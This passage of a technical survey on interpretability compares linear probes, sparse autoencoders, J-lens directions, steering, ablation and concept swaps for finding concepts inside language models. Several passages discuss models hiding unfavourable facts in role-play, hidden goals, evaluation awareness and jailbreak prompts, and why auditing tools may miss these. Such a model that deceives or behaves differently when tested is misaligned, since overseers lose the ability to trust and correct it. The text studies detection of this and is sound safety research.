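Much of a probe's direction may have little effect on what a model does, even when the probe was trained on that same model. Gurnee and colleagues built mean-difference probes for unspoken intermediate concepts in 90 factual questions, such as "China" in a question that only hints at the country. They split each probe into its J-space part, typically 10 to 15% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping one concept's J-space part for another's changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials, while swapping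 the much larger remainder did so in only 28%.

A probe can also miss a concept that the model does represent. The concept may be at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or the labels may divide the cases differently from the way the model does, as the labels "black" and "white" did for the discs in the Othello network. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but they have other problems.

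To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change that direction and observe the model's behaviour. Al Zami and colleagues did this in 27 role-play scenarios where the model had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. Adding the direction from their logistic probe lowered the rate at which the model disclosed the fact by 0.09, which was not distinguishable from no effect. Adding a direction built from deceptive and honest characters lowered the rate from 0.48 to 0.20. But the answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so this direction may reduce disclosure by changing how the model speaks rather than by making it decide to deceive.

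## Finding unsuspected concepts with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can train a probe only for a concept they have already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its dictionary of features from unlabelled activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature means. Training doesn't use the vocabulary, so a feature can represent a concept that has no corresponding token. This makes SAEs an obvious tool for finding unsuspected concepts, but several teams have published discouraging results, and researchers disagree about how much these results matter.

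### How an SAE builds its dictionary

An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation x, and the decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, so every strength in z is zero or positive. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. There are usually 16 to 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a factor of 32, which gave them 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

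loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from x. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some SAEs use a hard limit instead of this penalty. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

A two-dimensional example shows why a sparsity penalty can lead training to find a model's concepts. Suppose a model represents one concept along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), and the two never occur together. A dictionary with these two directions reconstructs either concept with one feature of strength 1, so the penalty is λ. A dictionary with (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs both concepts just as well, but the second concept requires two features, with strengths 0.6 and 0.8, so its penalty is 1.4λ. As long as all directions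 have length 1, the penalty steers training toward the concepts' own directions, although nobody specified them.

### From a feature to a label

The finished dictionary is a list of numbered directions. One way to label a feature is by the tokens it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens, and has a language model summarise the top and bottom tokens. A variant amplifies the feature while the model runs and records which tokens' scores change most.

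Researchers more commonly label a feature by the texts that activate it. Korznikov and colleagues, for instance, collected up to 15 texts on which a feature was most active and asked GPT-4o mini to describe what they had in common. A second copy of GPT-4o mini, given only this description, then sorted 100 new texts by whether they activated the feature, which half of them did. Its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score.

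Labels based on the texts that activate a feature can differ from labels based on the tokens it promotes, because a feature's causes and effects can differ. One feature in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study activated on sentences about business competition but promoted the concept of war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Labels based on texts were usually better at predicting which new sentences would activate a feature. Labels based on tokens were better at predicting how the model's writing would change when the researchers amplified the feature. The differences reached 15 to 30%. In most cases, labels that combined both sources did best on both tests.

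The tokens a feature promotes can be useless for identifying a non-lexical concept. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a loop-variable feature whose meaning is clear only from the code that activates it. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* found a similar limit with lists of the tokens closest to a feature's direction. The lists worked particularly well for features that respond to a specific word, but the list for one feature that seemed to respond to years lacked numbers. A reader of the post suggested that the feature responds to "94" only where the context makes it a year, so the token "94" on its own is a poor match.

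The same post describes another approach, similar to Patchscopes. It places a feature's direction in a prompt as if it were the vector of an unknown word, and asks the model to define the word. The approach worked well for a feature about mental images and insights, but less well for one about brief remarks, and it often required adjusting the settings by hand.

### When the texts give the wrong label

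Activating texts can also mislead, because many descriptions fit any small set of examples. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, labelled one feature as web development instructions, but new texts written to fit that label did not activate it. The feature responds to the programming language Dart and to objects such as the Flutter package. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Running the model on new texts written from the label exposed this mistake too.

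A label can also fit the texts it was based on but fail on others. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested this with Serbian, which is written in both Cyrillic and Latin alphabets. Features could keep their meaning through a complete change of script, language and wording. The labels were less reliable, and their miss rates for Serbian reached four times the single-language baseline. Miss rates also differed by a factor of up to 1.35 between the same sentences written in the two alphabets. For an auditor, this means a feature with an innocent label may respond to something more general than the label suggests.

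It is hard to tell whether a bad label comes from the SAE or from the explainer, the model that wrote the label. *DECODE* (2026) points out that there is no true list of a model's concepts to check labels against, so a low interpretability score could mean that the feature responds to unrelated things or that the explainer missed a pattern in the spelling or context. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates a description directly from the feature's decoder direction, without example texts. This is faster, but any model that turns vectors into sentences can confabulate, so these labels need the same check against new texts.

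### How many features a token list could describe

Gurnee and colleagues measured how many SAE features line up with a few tokens. They first use the J-lens to give every token a score for a feature's direction d:

s = W_U J d

They then calculate how sharply these scores peak, a statistic they call lens-kurtosis:

κ = average over all tokens of ((s − s̄)/σ)⁴ − 3

Here s̄ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. Subtracting 3 makes κ equal to 0 for a bell curve. The fourth power gives extreme scores a very large weight. If the scores of 100,000 tokens follow a bell curve except for ten tokens that score 20 standard deviations above the rest, κ is about 15.

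A high κ alone doesn't mean a feature represents an abstract concept, because a feature that simply makes the model say "limit" next would also have a high κ. Gurnee and colleagues call this a motor feature. They classify a feature as motor if, at the positions where it is most active, the actual next token is among its top ten lens tokens more than 10% of the time.

The "numeric constraints and ranges" feature has a κ of 20.9, which puts it in the top 0.1% of the dictionary. It activates on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model is not about to say "limit". The loop-variable feature has a κ of only 0.3. After excluding motor features, Gurnee and colleagues found that the share of features with a κ above their baseline starts to rise about a third of the way through the model and peaks at about 15% of the dictionary.

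The 15% figure counts each feature once, no matter how often it activates. Features in the J-space activate more strongly than the average feature, but in the later part of the middle layers they activate less often.

### What could hide among the other features

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the features with low κ mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping. This is plausible, since producing correct text requires a lot of both. But they support the claim with representative examples, not a count by topic. Even rare exceptions could be numerous, because the dictionary they examined at the layer halfway through the model has a million features, and 1% of that would be 10,000.

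Some abstract concepts should also have a low κ. If a concept raises the scores of 1,000 tokens out of 100,000 by two standard deviations each, κ is only about 0.14, lower than for the loop variable. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that some abstract concepts work this way. Someone has to read the activating texts to tell such a concept from bookkeeping, because κ is low for both.

Even the texts might not be enough. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) asks whether a feature could correspond to abnormal behaviour that its automatic label doesn't mention. This could easily happen if the behaviour is rare, because a label usually summarises the strongest activations in a collection of ordinary text, and a model may do nothing suspicious while reading that text. So it makes sense to look for features that are unusually active in suspicious transcripts, whatever their κ or label,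 and then collect more texts for those features.

### Poor results on known concepts

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, they should be good inputs for a probe. A probe that combines a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn incidental patterns than one that can use every coordinate of the activation. Two teams tested this idea in 2025.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names or front-page headlines. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two answers, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this method with five standard ones that used Gemma-2-9B's activations directly.

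Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's options improves results. For each task, they chose the method that scored best on validation data, then measured its score on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, SAE probes scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the options slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabeling up to half of the examples. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings.

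SAE probes also did worse than ordinary logistic regression on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The features chosen for the probe included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials in scientific experiments. On this task and one other, keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. So some SAE probes rely on incidental patterns, the problem they were supposed to avoid. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, promising results repeatedly misled the team at first, and the improvements disappeared when they found a strong enough baseline.

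At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied whether a user intends harm, a concept closer to AI safety. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of a different kind. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request) and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to list synonyms for the text's key words. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test prompts. No single SAE feature fit even the training data well. Probes using about 20 features did, but performed noticeably worse than the linear probe on the test prompts.

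Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's basic concepts, or the SAE may lack some of the features it needs. The SAE may also represent misleading patterns as clearly as the real concept, in which case using only a few features would not protect against them. Further training on chat data closed about half of the gap, which suggests that a poor dictionary was part of the problem. The team nevertheless decided to give SAE research a lower priority. By December 2025, it had also moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to work that it could test on practical tasks (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

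### Are SAEs better at discovery?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept these negative results but argue that they concern the wrong use of SAEs. Researchers must already have chosen a concept before they can detect it, steer a model towards it or remove it. Other methods are good at these tasks. A probe can use all the information in an activation, whereas an SAE's reconstruction usually loses some of it. But a probe can't produce a list of candidate concepts.

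Their main example of discovery uses news headlines and the number of readers each attracted. Researchers trained an SAE on vectors that summarise the headlines, selected the features that best predicted readership, and labelled them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Another team used features to compare two language models and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

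Peng and colleagues also describe work that used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model adds 36 and 59. The active features included one for a units digit of 5 and one for sums of roughly 40 and roughly 50, which combine to give 95. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "roughly 40 plus roughly 50", and no token names it, so this feature is a good example of an unsuspected non-lexical concept.

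An SAE's mistakes are less serious when researchers use it to generate hypotheses than when they use it as a detector, which has to be right each time. If a feature leads researchers to suspect that surprising headlines attract readers, they can label headlines for surprise and test the claim without the SAE. The hypotheses therefore only have to be right often enough to be worth checking.

Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that the researcher doesn't know which concept answers the question. The concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise. Most of their evidence therefore shows that SAEs can select a relevant concept from many familiar ones. It is weaker evidence that SAEs can find concepts people have never described. Several of the examples also concern patterns in a collection of texts, not the concepts a particular model is using.

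The distinction between known and unknown concepts doesn't explain all the negative results either. Smith and colleagues did find SAEs useful for discovery. A feature for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They might never have noticed this flaw in their data without the SAE. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by running an ordinary linear probe over a large collection of text and reading the passages that activated it most. So when there are two labelled groups to compare, an SAE may have no special advantage even for discovery.

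SAEs are most useful when a researcher has a single strange transcript and nothing obvious to compare it with. The researcher then has no data to train a linear probe on, but can still use an SAE to list the active features. The addition example fits this description, though it is only one case and doesn't compare SAEs with other methods. Auditors have also used SAEs to look for hidden objectives.

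### Comparing SAEs with random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether SAEs find the right directions at all. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known concepts, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the right number of features and level of sparsity, which a researcher studying a real model wouldn't know.

When all concepts were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 concepts. A concept counted as recovered if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. One of these three designs recovered 3 concepts, while the fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the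 others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. SAEs may therefore miss a hidden goal or a suspicion of being tested, because these may be active in only a tiny share of the training text.

The second experiment used real activations and dictionaries that were only partly trainable. In the most successful version, each direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, this version had an average interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. Its scores were also close to the normal SAE's for predicting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and for changing one fact by editing features (0.73 against 0.72).

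These results are less damaging than they first appear, because the dictionaries could still learn a lot. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point. With random directions that stayed fixed, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell to about 0.6. But even these directions could match a normal SAE at predicting a concept from a single feature. Among tens of thousands of features, some will fit almost any concept by chance. A feature that is active on most test prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model has a concept of being tested, unless the feature also predicts new cases and does better than the best feature in a random dictionary.

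Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a reason to abandon them. Unlike concepts in real text, their synthetic concepts occurred independently of one another, so the recovery rates may not hold for language models.

### What a dictionary of single directions misses

An SAE gives each feature one direction, but some concepts need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues (2024), cited in *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026), propose that some of a model's representations are irreducibly multidimensional. The days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, are a simple example. An SAE can reconstruct the circle with seven features, one pointing at each day and correctly labelled "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on. Working out which day comes four days after Friday amounts to moving four-sevenths of the way round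 the circle, but no single feature represents position in the week. To find the circle, a researcher would have to notice that the seven directions lie in one plane.

Quantities cause a similar problem. One feature that Peng and colleagues list responds to two-digit numbers between 10 and 20. If a model represents a quantity along a curve, an SAE may divide the curve into short overlapping pieces, with a feature for each. Sonnet 4.5 can track the length of a line of text, and an SAE could split that length into dozens of features for different ranges. Each feature would look like a minor detail, and someone would have to put them together to see the concept of line length.

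Tang and colleagues try to describe the whole region that a concept's activations occupy. They fit a cone around the average direction and limit it to the range of lengths found in the examples. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the regions contained about 94% of new examples. A useful region must also exclude activations without the concept, which they measure with a score where 0.5 means no separation. Concepts defined by particular words scored 0.786 on average, while human-labelled categories of meaning scored only 0.566. Part of the reason may be that each cone is wide enough to include its most unusual example. Still, a simple shape around one central direction seems to describe words better than it does more abstract categories.

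SAEs can also divide concepts in unhelpful ways. *DECODE* describes cases in which two features share one concept with no clear boundary between them, so neither is active every time the concept is present. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. If the concept "dog" always comes with the concept "animal", the SAE can activate one fewer feature by building the animal direction into the dog feature. The animal feature then stays inactive on texts about dogs. A feature for "this is a test" could likewise stay inactive on coding tests if the dictionary also had a feature for coding tests.

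The sparsity penalty can also merge concepts. If two concepts have directions at right angles and usually appear together, each at strength 1, representing them with separate features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs a strength of √2 to represent both, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. An SAE could therefore combine the recognition of a test and the good behaviour that usually follows it into one feature, whose label might mention only one of them.

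Finally, the features don't reconstruct all of the activation, and the missing part is x − x̂. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a normal SAE left about 15% of the variance unexplained. Smith and colleagues tested whether this loss matters by training a linear probe for harmful intent on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. On prompts similar to the training data, the AUROC fell by only 0.0018. On new kinds of prompts it fell by 0.048, and by 0.039 after extra training on chat data. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed to recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and better feature labels could not have recovered it.

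## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the concept

To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers change an activation while the model runs and check whether the output changes as they would expect if the model used the concept. This requires a direction for the concept but not a token, so the method suits concepts that have no word. But almost any large enough change to an activation alters the output, and even a well-controlled change can affect it through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

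### Steering, ablation and swapping

Steering adds a direction v to the activation h with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Ablation removes whatever the activation already has along v. If v has length 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Steering tests whether adding the concept's direction to the model's activations can produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on that direction. If ablation doesn't change the behaviour, the model may still represent the concept along another direction.

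A swap exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Put the two directions in the columns of a matrix V. Its pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amount of each direction in the activation, as a pair of numbers c:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + αV(c_swapped − c)

Here c_swapped is c with its two entries exchanged, and α is normally 1. If the directions are the first two coordinate axes and h = (3, 0.5, 7), the swap gives (0.5, 3, 7). Setting α = 2 overshoots to (−2, 5.5, 7).

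*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies such swaps to J-lens directions. When Sonnet 4.5 was completing the sentence about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. This is better evidence than a steering result because a model that was merely damaged would be unlikely to give the particular answer predicted for the swap. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

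The direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the directions for the answers and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier, as expected if the model first works out the animal and then its number of legs.

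### Controls

The simplest control is to repeat the intervention with random vectors of the same length. If these change the behaviour just as much, the original result is not evidence that the model uses the concept. A vector for a different concept of the same kind is a stricter control, because a model may respond more to any real concept than to a random vector.

Gurnee and colleagues used the stricter version in an experiment on avoiding a word. A sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France, and the model had to name a different country. Ablating the "France" direction between 38% and 54% of the model's depth made it wrongly answer "France" about five times as often. An equally large change to another country's direction had a much smaller effect. The "France" ablation barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, so the model seems to need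 this direction at these layers to avoid the word but not to say it. The same kind of control matters when a model behaves worse after researchers ablate evaluation awareness, since general damage to the model might also worsen its behavior.

Researchers also need to try a range of strengths, because a single value of α can be too small to reveal a real effect or so large that the model writes nonsense. Reporting only the best strength makes a method look better than it is unless the researchers choose that strength using separate prompts.

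Finally, researchers must check that the text stays coherent after the intervention. Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-lens directions while models described their own experience. Sonnet 4.5 and two Opus models still wrote fluently, but their language became more mechanical. Equally large control changes did not cause this shift. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its style changed, so the experiment couldn't show whether its style depends on these directions.

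### Vectors that steer but have no readable tokens

Function vectors, the directions that seem to encode an instruction such as "give the opposite", are a good test of how steering relates to token lists. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built them by comparing prompts with and without worked examples:

function vector = mean of h with examples − mean of h without examples

Each of the 15 prompts with examples gave five solved cases and then a new word, while the other 15 gave only the new word. Nadaf then added the vector to the last position of a bare prompt and checked whether the model carried out the task. The study covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities, Spanish translation and spelling a word backwards, with eight wordings of each. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

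For every task and model, Nadaf also applied the logit lens. A task counted as steerable if accuracy with the vector exceeded 10%, and as decodable if the right token was in the lens's top ten for more than 10% of prompts at the best layer. These are the counts for the 72 combinations:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

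Nadaf had expected cases where the lens could decode the answer but steering failed, and found only three, all on Mistral. In ten cases, steering worked although the lens did not decode the answer. For capital cities on base Llama, adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy with the best wording, while the lens reached at most 5.6% at any layer.

The exact counts are slightly unreliable. Hypernyms ("a robin is a type of …") on base Llama are among the ten, but their average accuracy was 8.5%, below the 10% cutoff. Two of the three reverse cases involve flipping the sentiment of a phrase. The lens only had to classify the phrase as positive or negative, so guessing should be enough to pass the cutoff.

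The vectors seem to represent the task and not its wording. On base Llama, an antonym vector had an accuracy of 73.8% on the wording it came from and 74.4% on the other seven, but the Spanish vector's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 65.6%. Models that were better at a task without examples were easier to steer towards it, which suggests that the vectors trigger abilities the model already has.

### Was the answer hidden or absent?

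The lens was applied to unsteered activations, and in seven of those ten cases the unsteered model answered correctly less than 10% of the time. The model may not have worked out the answer in those seven, so they don't show that it had the answer somewhere the lens couldn't read it. On the colours of objects, for example, the instruction-tuned Mistral was right 2% of the time without steering, and the lens found almost nothing. With steering, the lens found the right colour for up to 91.8% of prompts, so the vector evidently made the model compute an answer that had not been there before.

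Llama and Gemma behaved differently. For capital cities on base Llama, the lens decoded the answer for at most 7.8% of prompts, even after successful steering. Nadaf suggests that the vectors in these models change what the attention blocks read or how the feed-forward blocks respond, without writing anything the lens can decode.

A less interesting possibility is that the capital came after some other token, or that the lens check used a different form of the token, such as one without a leading space. At the last layer the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so it should have shown "Paris" there if steering had made that the next token. But the model could produce up to five tokens, and an answer anywhere among them counted as correct. The remaining three of the ten cases all involve naming a word's first letter, and their scores are also hard to interpret because a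 single letter can easily appear in the output by chance.

Nadaf then trained a small neural network to find the answers in the unsteered activations, testing it on new words and comparing it with a control network trained on shuffled labels. It succeeded in five of the ten cases. The clearest success was with first letters on the instruction-tuned Gemma, where the right letter was in the network's top ten for 91.2% of prompts, against 34.6% for the control. This is good evidence that the activations contained the letter in a form the logit lens missed. The result for capital cities on base Llama is more ambiguous. The network did best at layer 2 of 32, where the activation may contain little more than the country's name, so the network may have been inferring the capital from the name rather than reading it from the activation.

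Nadaf regards the other five cases, which no decoder could read, as the strongest evidence. They seem to be weak evidence of anything hidden, because the network also missed answers that were plainly there. For plurals on base Gemma, the logit lens found 80% of the answers and the network found none, probably because it could not produce words that were never answers in its training data. Three of the five cases concern colours, with only about eight possible answers. A top-ten list can include all of them, so the control network scored at least as well as the real one, and the comparison could not have detected the colour even if it was present.

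The vectors' own token lists are separate evidence, to which the objection about unsteered activations doesn't apply. When Nadaf multiplied the vectors by the unembedding matrix, the top tokens were fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman", even for tasks with more than 90% accuracy. On average, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers for any input in the task. The vector for the first-letter task was a partial exception, since it promoted single characters, though not the right ones. A simplified tuned lens that rescales and shifts each coordinate hardly helped. Nadaf didn't try the J-lens, which might do better at the early layers where these vectors work best.

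*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2024) had reported a similar but less extreme result. Todd and colleagues built their vectors from the outputs of a few attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block). The tokens these vectors promoted were often related to the task's possible answers, but new vectors constructed to promote the same tokens worked much less well, so the tokens captured only part of what made the original vectors effective. The two studies' tokens may differ in coherence because Nadaf's subtraction also includes anything else that changes when a prompt contains examples.

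Function vectors are therefore good evidence that a direction can control a model's behavior even when no tokens usefully describe that direction. They are much weaker evidence that models contain finished answers that a lens can't detect.

### Splitting a concept's vector in two

Most of a named concept's vector lies outside the J-space, so Gurnee and colleagues tested which part matters for what the model reports. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered, they could see "Soccer" in the J-lens. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

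They then repeated the swap with the "Tell me about" concept vectors described earlier. They approximated each vector with 16 J-lens directions and treated the rest of the vector as the remainder. A trial counted as a success if the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers.

| What they swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens directions | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
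| The remainder | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in every later layer, the remainder had no effect. Later layers had apparently been using the remainder to rebuild the concept in the J-space.

These results have two limitations. First, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same length. The J-space part accounts for only 6 to 7% of a vector's variance, or about a quarter of its length, so rescaling made it almost four times as strong relative to the remainder as it naturally is. The results therefore show how effective each direction is for its length, not how much each part normally contributes. Second, J-lens directions are by definition the ones that dispose the model to say a word, so it isn't surprising that they control which word it says.

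The two-step questions avoid this second problem because the model never says the concept that the researchers swap. On these questions too, the J-space part of a probe's direction changed the answer more often than the remainder did. When the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates fixed, the remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6%. This makes it more likely that the model reasons with the J-space part.

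If a model can report and reason with concepts mainly through directions aligned with words, it may be unable to report a concept that has no word. It could still use that concept in other ways.

### Where swaps fail

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one swap works for many questions. For example, they made the same France-to-China swap in prompts asking for the capital, language or continent of France. They used four kinds of concept with four questions each, for a total of 192 trials. As noted earlier, swaps usually worked for countries but never for numbers. They worked some of the time for months and rarely for animals, with 34 successes in 96 trials across the two. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised total successes from 76 to 101.

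When a swap failed, the model usually gave its original answer, but the answer for the new concept often appeared further down its ranking. Failures were concentrated where the original concept had only a weak J-lens activation before the swap. A swap exchanges the amounts already present along each concept's direction, so if the amount for "seven" is small, there is little to exchange. This may be why the number swaps never worked.

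Line length is a clearer case of a swap failing even though the model must be using the information. When Sonnet 4.5 reported the number of characters in a line, swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give the first letter of the count, the same swap changed "F" to "S". But when it was continuing the passage, the swap didn't move its line breaks, so it must have been using a representation of line length that the swap didn't affect.

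To see how general this is, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position. They spared any token the model was already likely to say next, because removing its direction might have stopped the model from giving an answer it had already worked out. Performance on sentiment classification and on finding an answer in a passage hardly changed, even when they did this over many layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

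An intervention tests a particular direction on a particular task. A hidden goal could influence how a model classifies its situation without any J-lens swap revealing it, even though similar swaps can change the word a model plans to rhyme on.

### Asking the model about an injected concept

Researchers can also use steering to add a concept to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this test. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 answered yes and named the right concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and steering strength.

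A "yes" alone is weak evidence that the model detected the injection, because the same post found that in open models the injection also made "yes" more likely for unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates with no false positives, and better detection when the model answers as its trained assistant character. The lack of false positives rules out a model that always says yes, but it doesn't rule out a bias caused by the injection, because false positives are measured in runs without one. Naming the right concept is better evidence. The ability also seems to vary between models. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports a negative result after testing two concepts at five injection strengths.

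Gurnee and colleagues avoided the yes-or-no problem by starting the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought. When they added the J-lens direction for "lightning" to the user's message, the model output "lightning" at the right point in the answer and not earlier. This worked for most of the concepts they tried. The J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as well as the pure J-lens direction, while the rest of the vector produced few reports even at several times the strength.

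In the forum post *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, Viswanath tested whether another method could read the remainder in Llama-3.3-70B if the model couldn't report it. The model named the injected concept from its J-space part 80% of the time. It never named the concept from the remainder, and often denied that there was any injected thought. Anthropic's released natural language autoencoder (NLA) named the concept from either part every time. The remainder did affect the model's output, making the concept's own token far more likely on neutral text.

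The denials are striking, but Viswanath chose the dividing line between the two parts after seeing results. The J-space part was first defined using the 200 strongest directions of the Jacobian. The expected pattern appeared with six concepts but reversed with 16, when the model named the remainder about half the time and never named the J-space part. Viswanath then tried other sizes and settled on 2,000 directions because they gave the cleanest result, so that choice needs a test on new concepts.

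This split also differs from the one in the original paper, which picks a few token directions for each concept. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so a fixed set of 2,000 directions would contain about 24% of a random vector's variance. It contained about 30% of the variance of these concept vectors, which is not much more.

Viswanath also combined the J-space part of one concept with the remainder of another. The model named a concept in only three of 12 trials. Each time it named the concept that supplied the J-space part, but three answers are weak evidence. In one of these trials, it named "justice" when the remainder came from "loneliness".

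The NLA result is firmer. When the researcher injected complete concept vectors at low strength, the NLA named the concept in 46% of cases. It never did so without the injection, so it wasn't inferring the concept from the text. Its output still included false details, such as a reference to the Batman franchise. Because the vector was injected, the test shows that an NLA can recognise a direction outside the J-space, but not that models normally use that direction.

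### Why a successful intervention can mislead

Intervening on a direction can produce the expected output even if the model never uses the direction in that way. Nadaf cites work by Makelov, Lange and Nanda on an illusion of this kind, in which the intervention activates a "dormant pathway".

Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second strongly affects the output, but it is 0 for every normal input. The activations are then (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it.

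An experiment could intervene along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. On an input without the concept, it would replace the activation's component along this direction with the component from an input that has the concept. This changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output changes because the second coordinate is now active. The model uses neither coordinate for the concept, since the first only correlates with it and the second is never active without an intervention. Yet the experiment appears to have found the direction the model uses for the concept.

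Copying each coordinate separately exposes the mistake. Copying the first doesn't change the output because no later layer uses it, and copying the second doesn't because it is 0 in both cases. Checking whether the altered activation looks like one the model produces on ordinary text also helps. A random direction wouldn't reliably reveal the illusion, since most don't combine the two coordinates in the way that produces it.

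Many different directions can also have the same effect. Nadaf cites a 2024 experiment by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors, each of which made a model write code. Many disturbances in an early layer probably lead the later layers to the same behaviour, since it seems unlikely that the model has 800 separate concepts of writing code. Nadaf's own data fit this explanation. After accounting for the task, the similarity between two function vectors explained at most another 1.1 percentage points of the variation in how well they transferred between wordings.

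Successful steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour. To argue that the model normally uses that direction, researchers also need to show that it is active when the behaviour occurs naturally and that removing it in those cases weakens the behaviour.

### How well steering works

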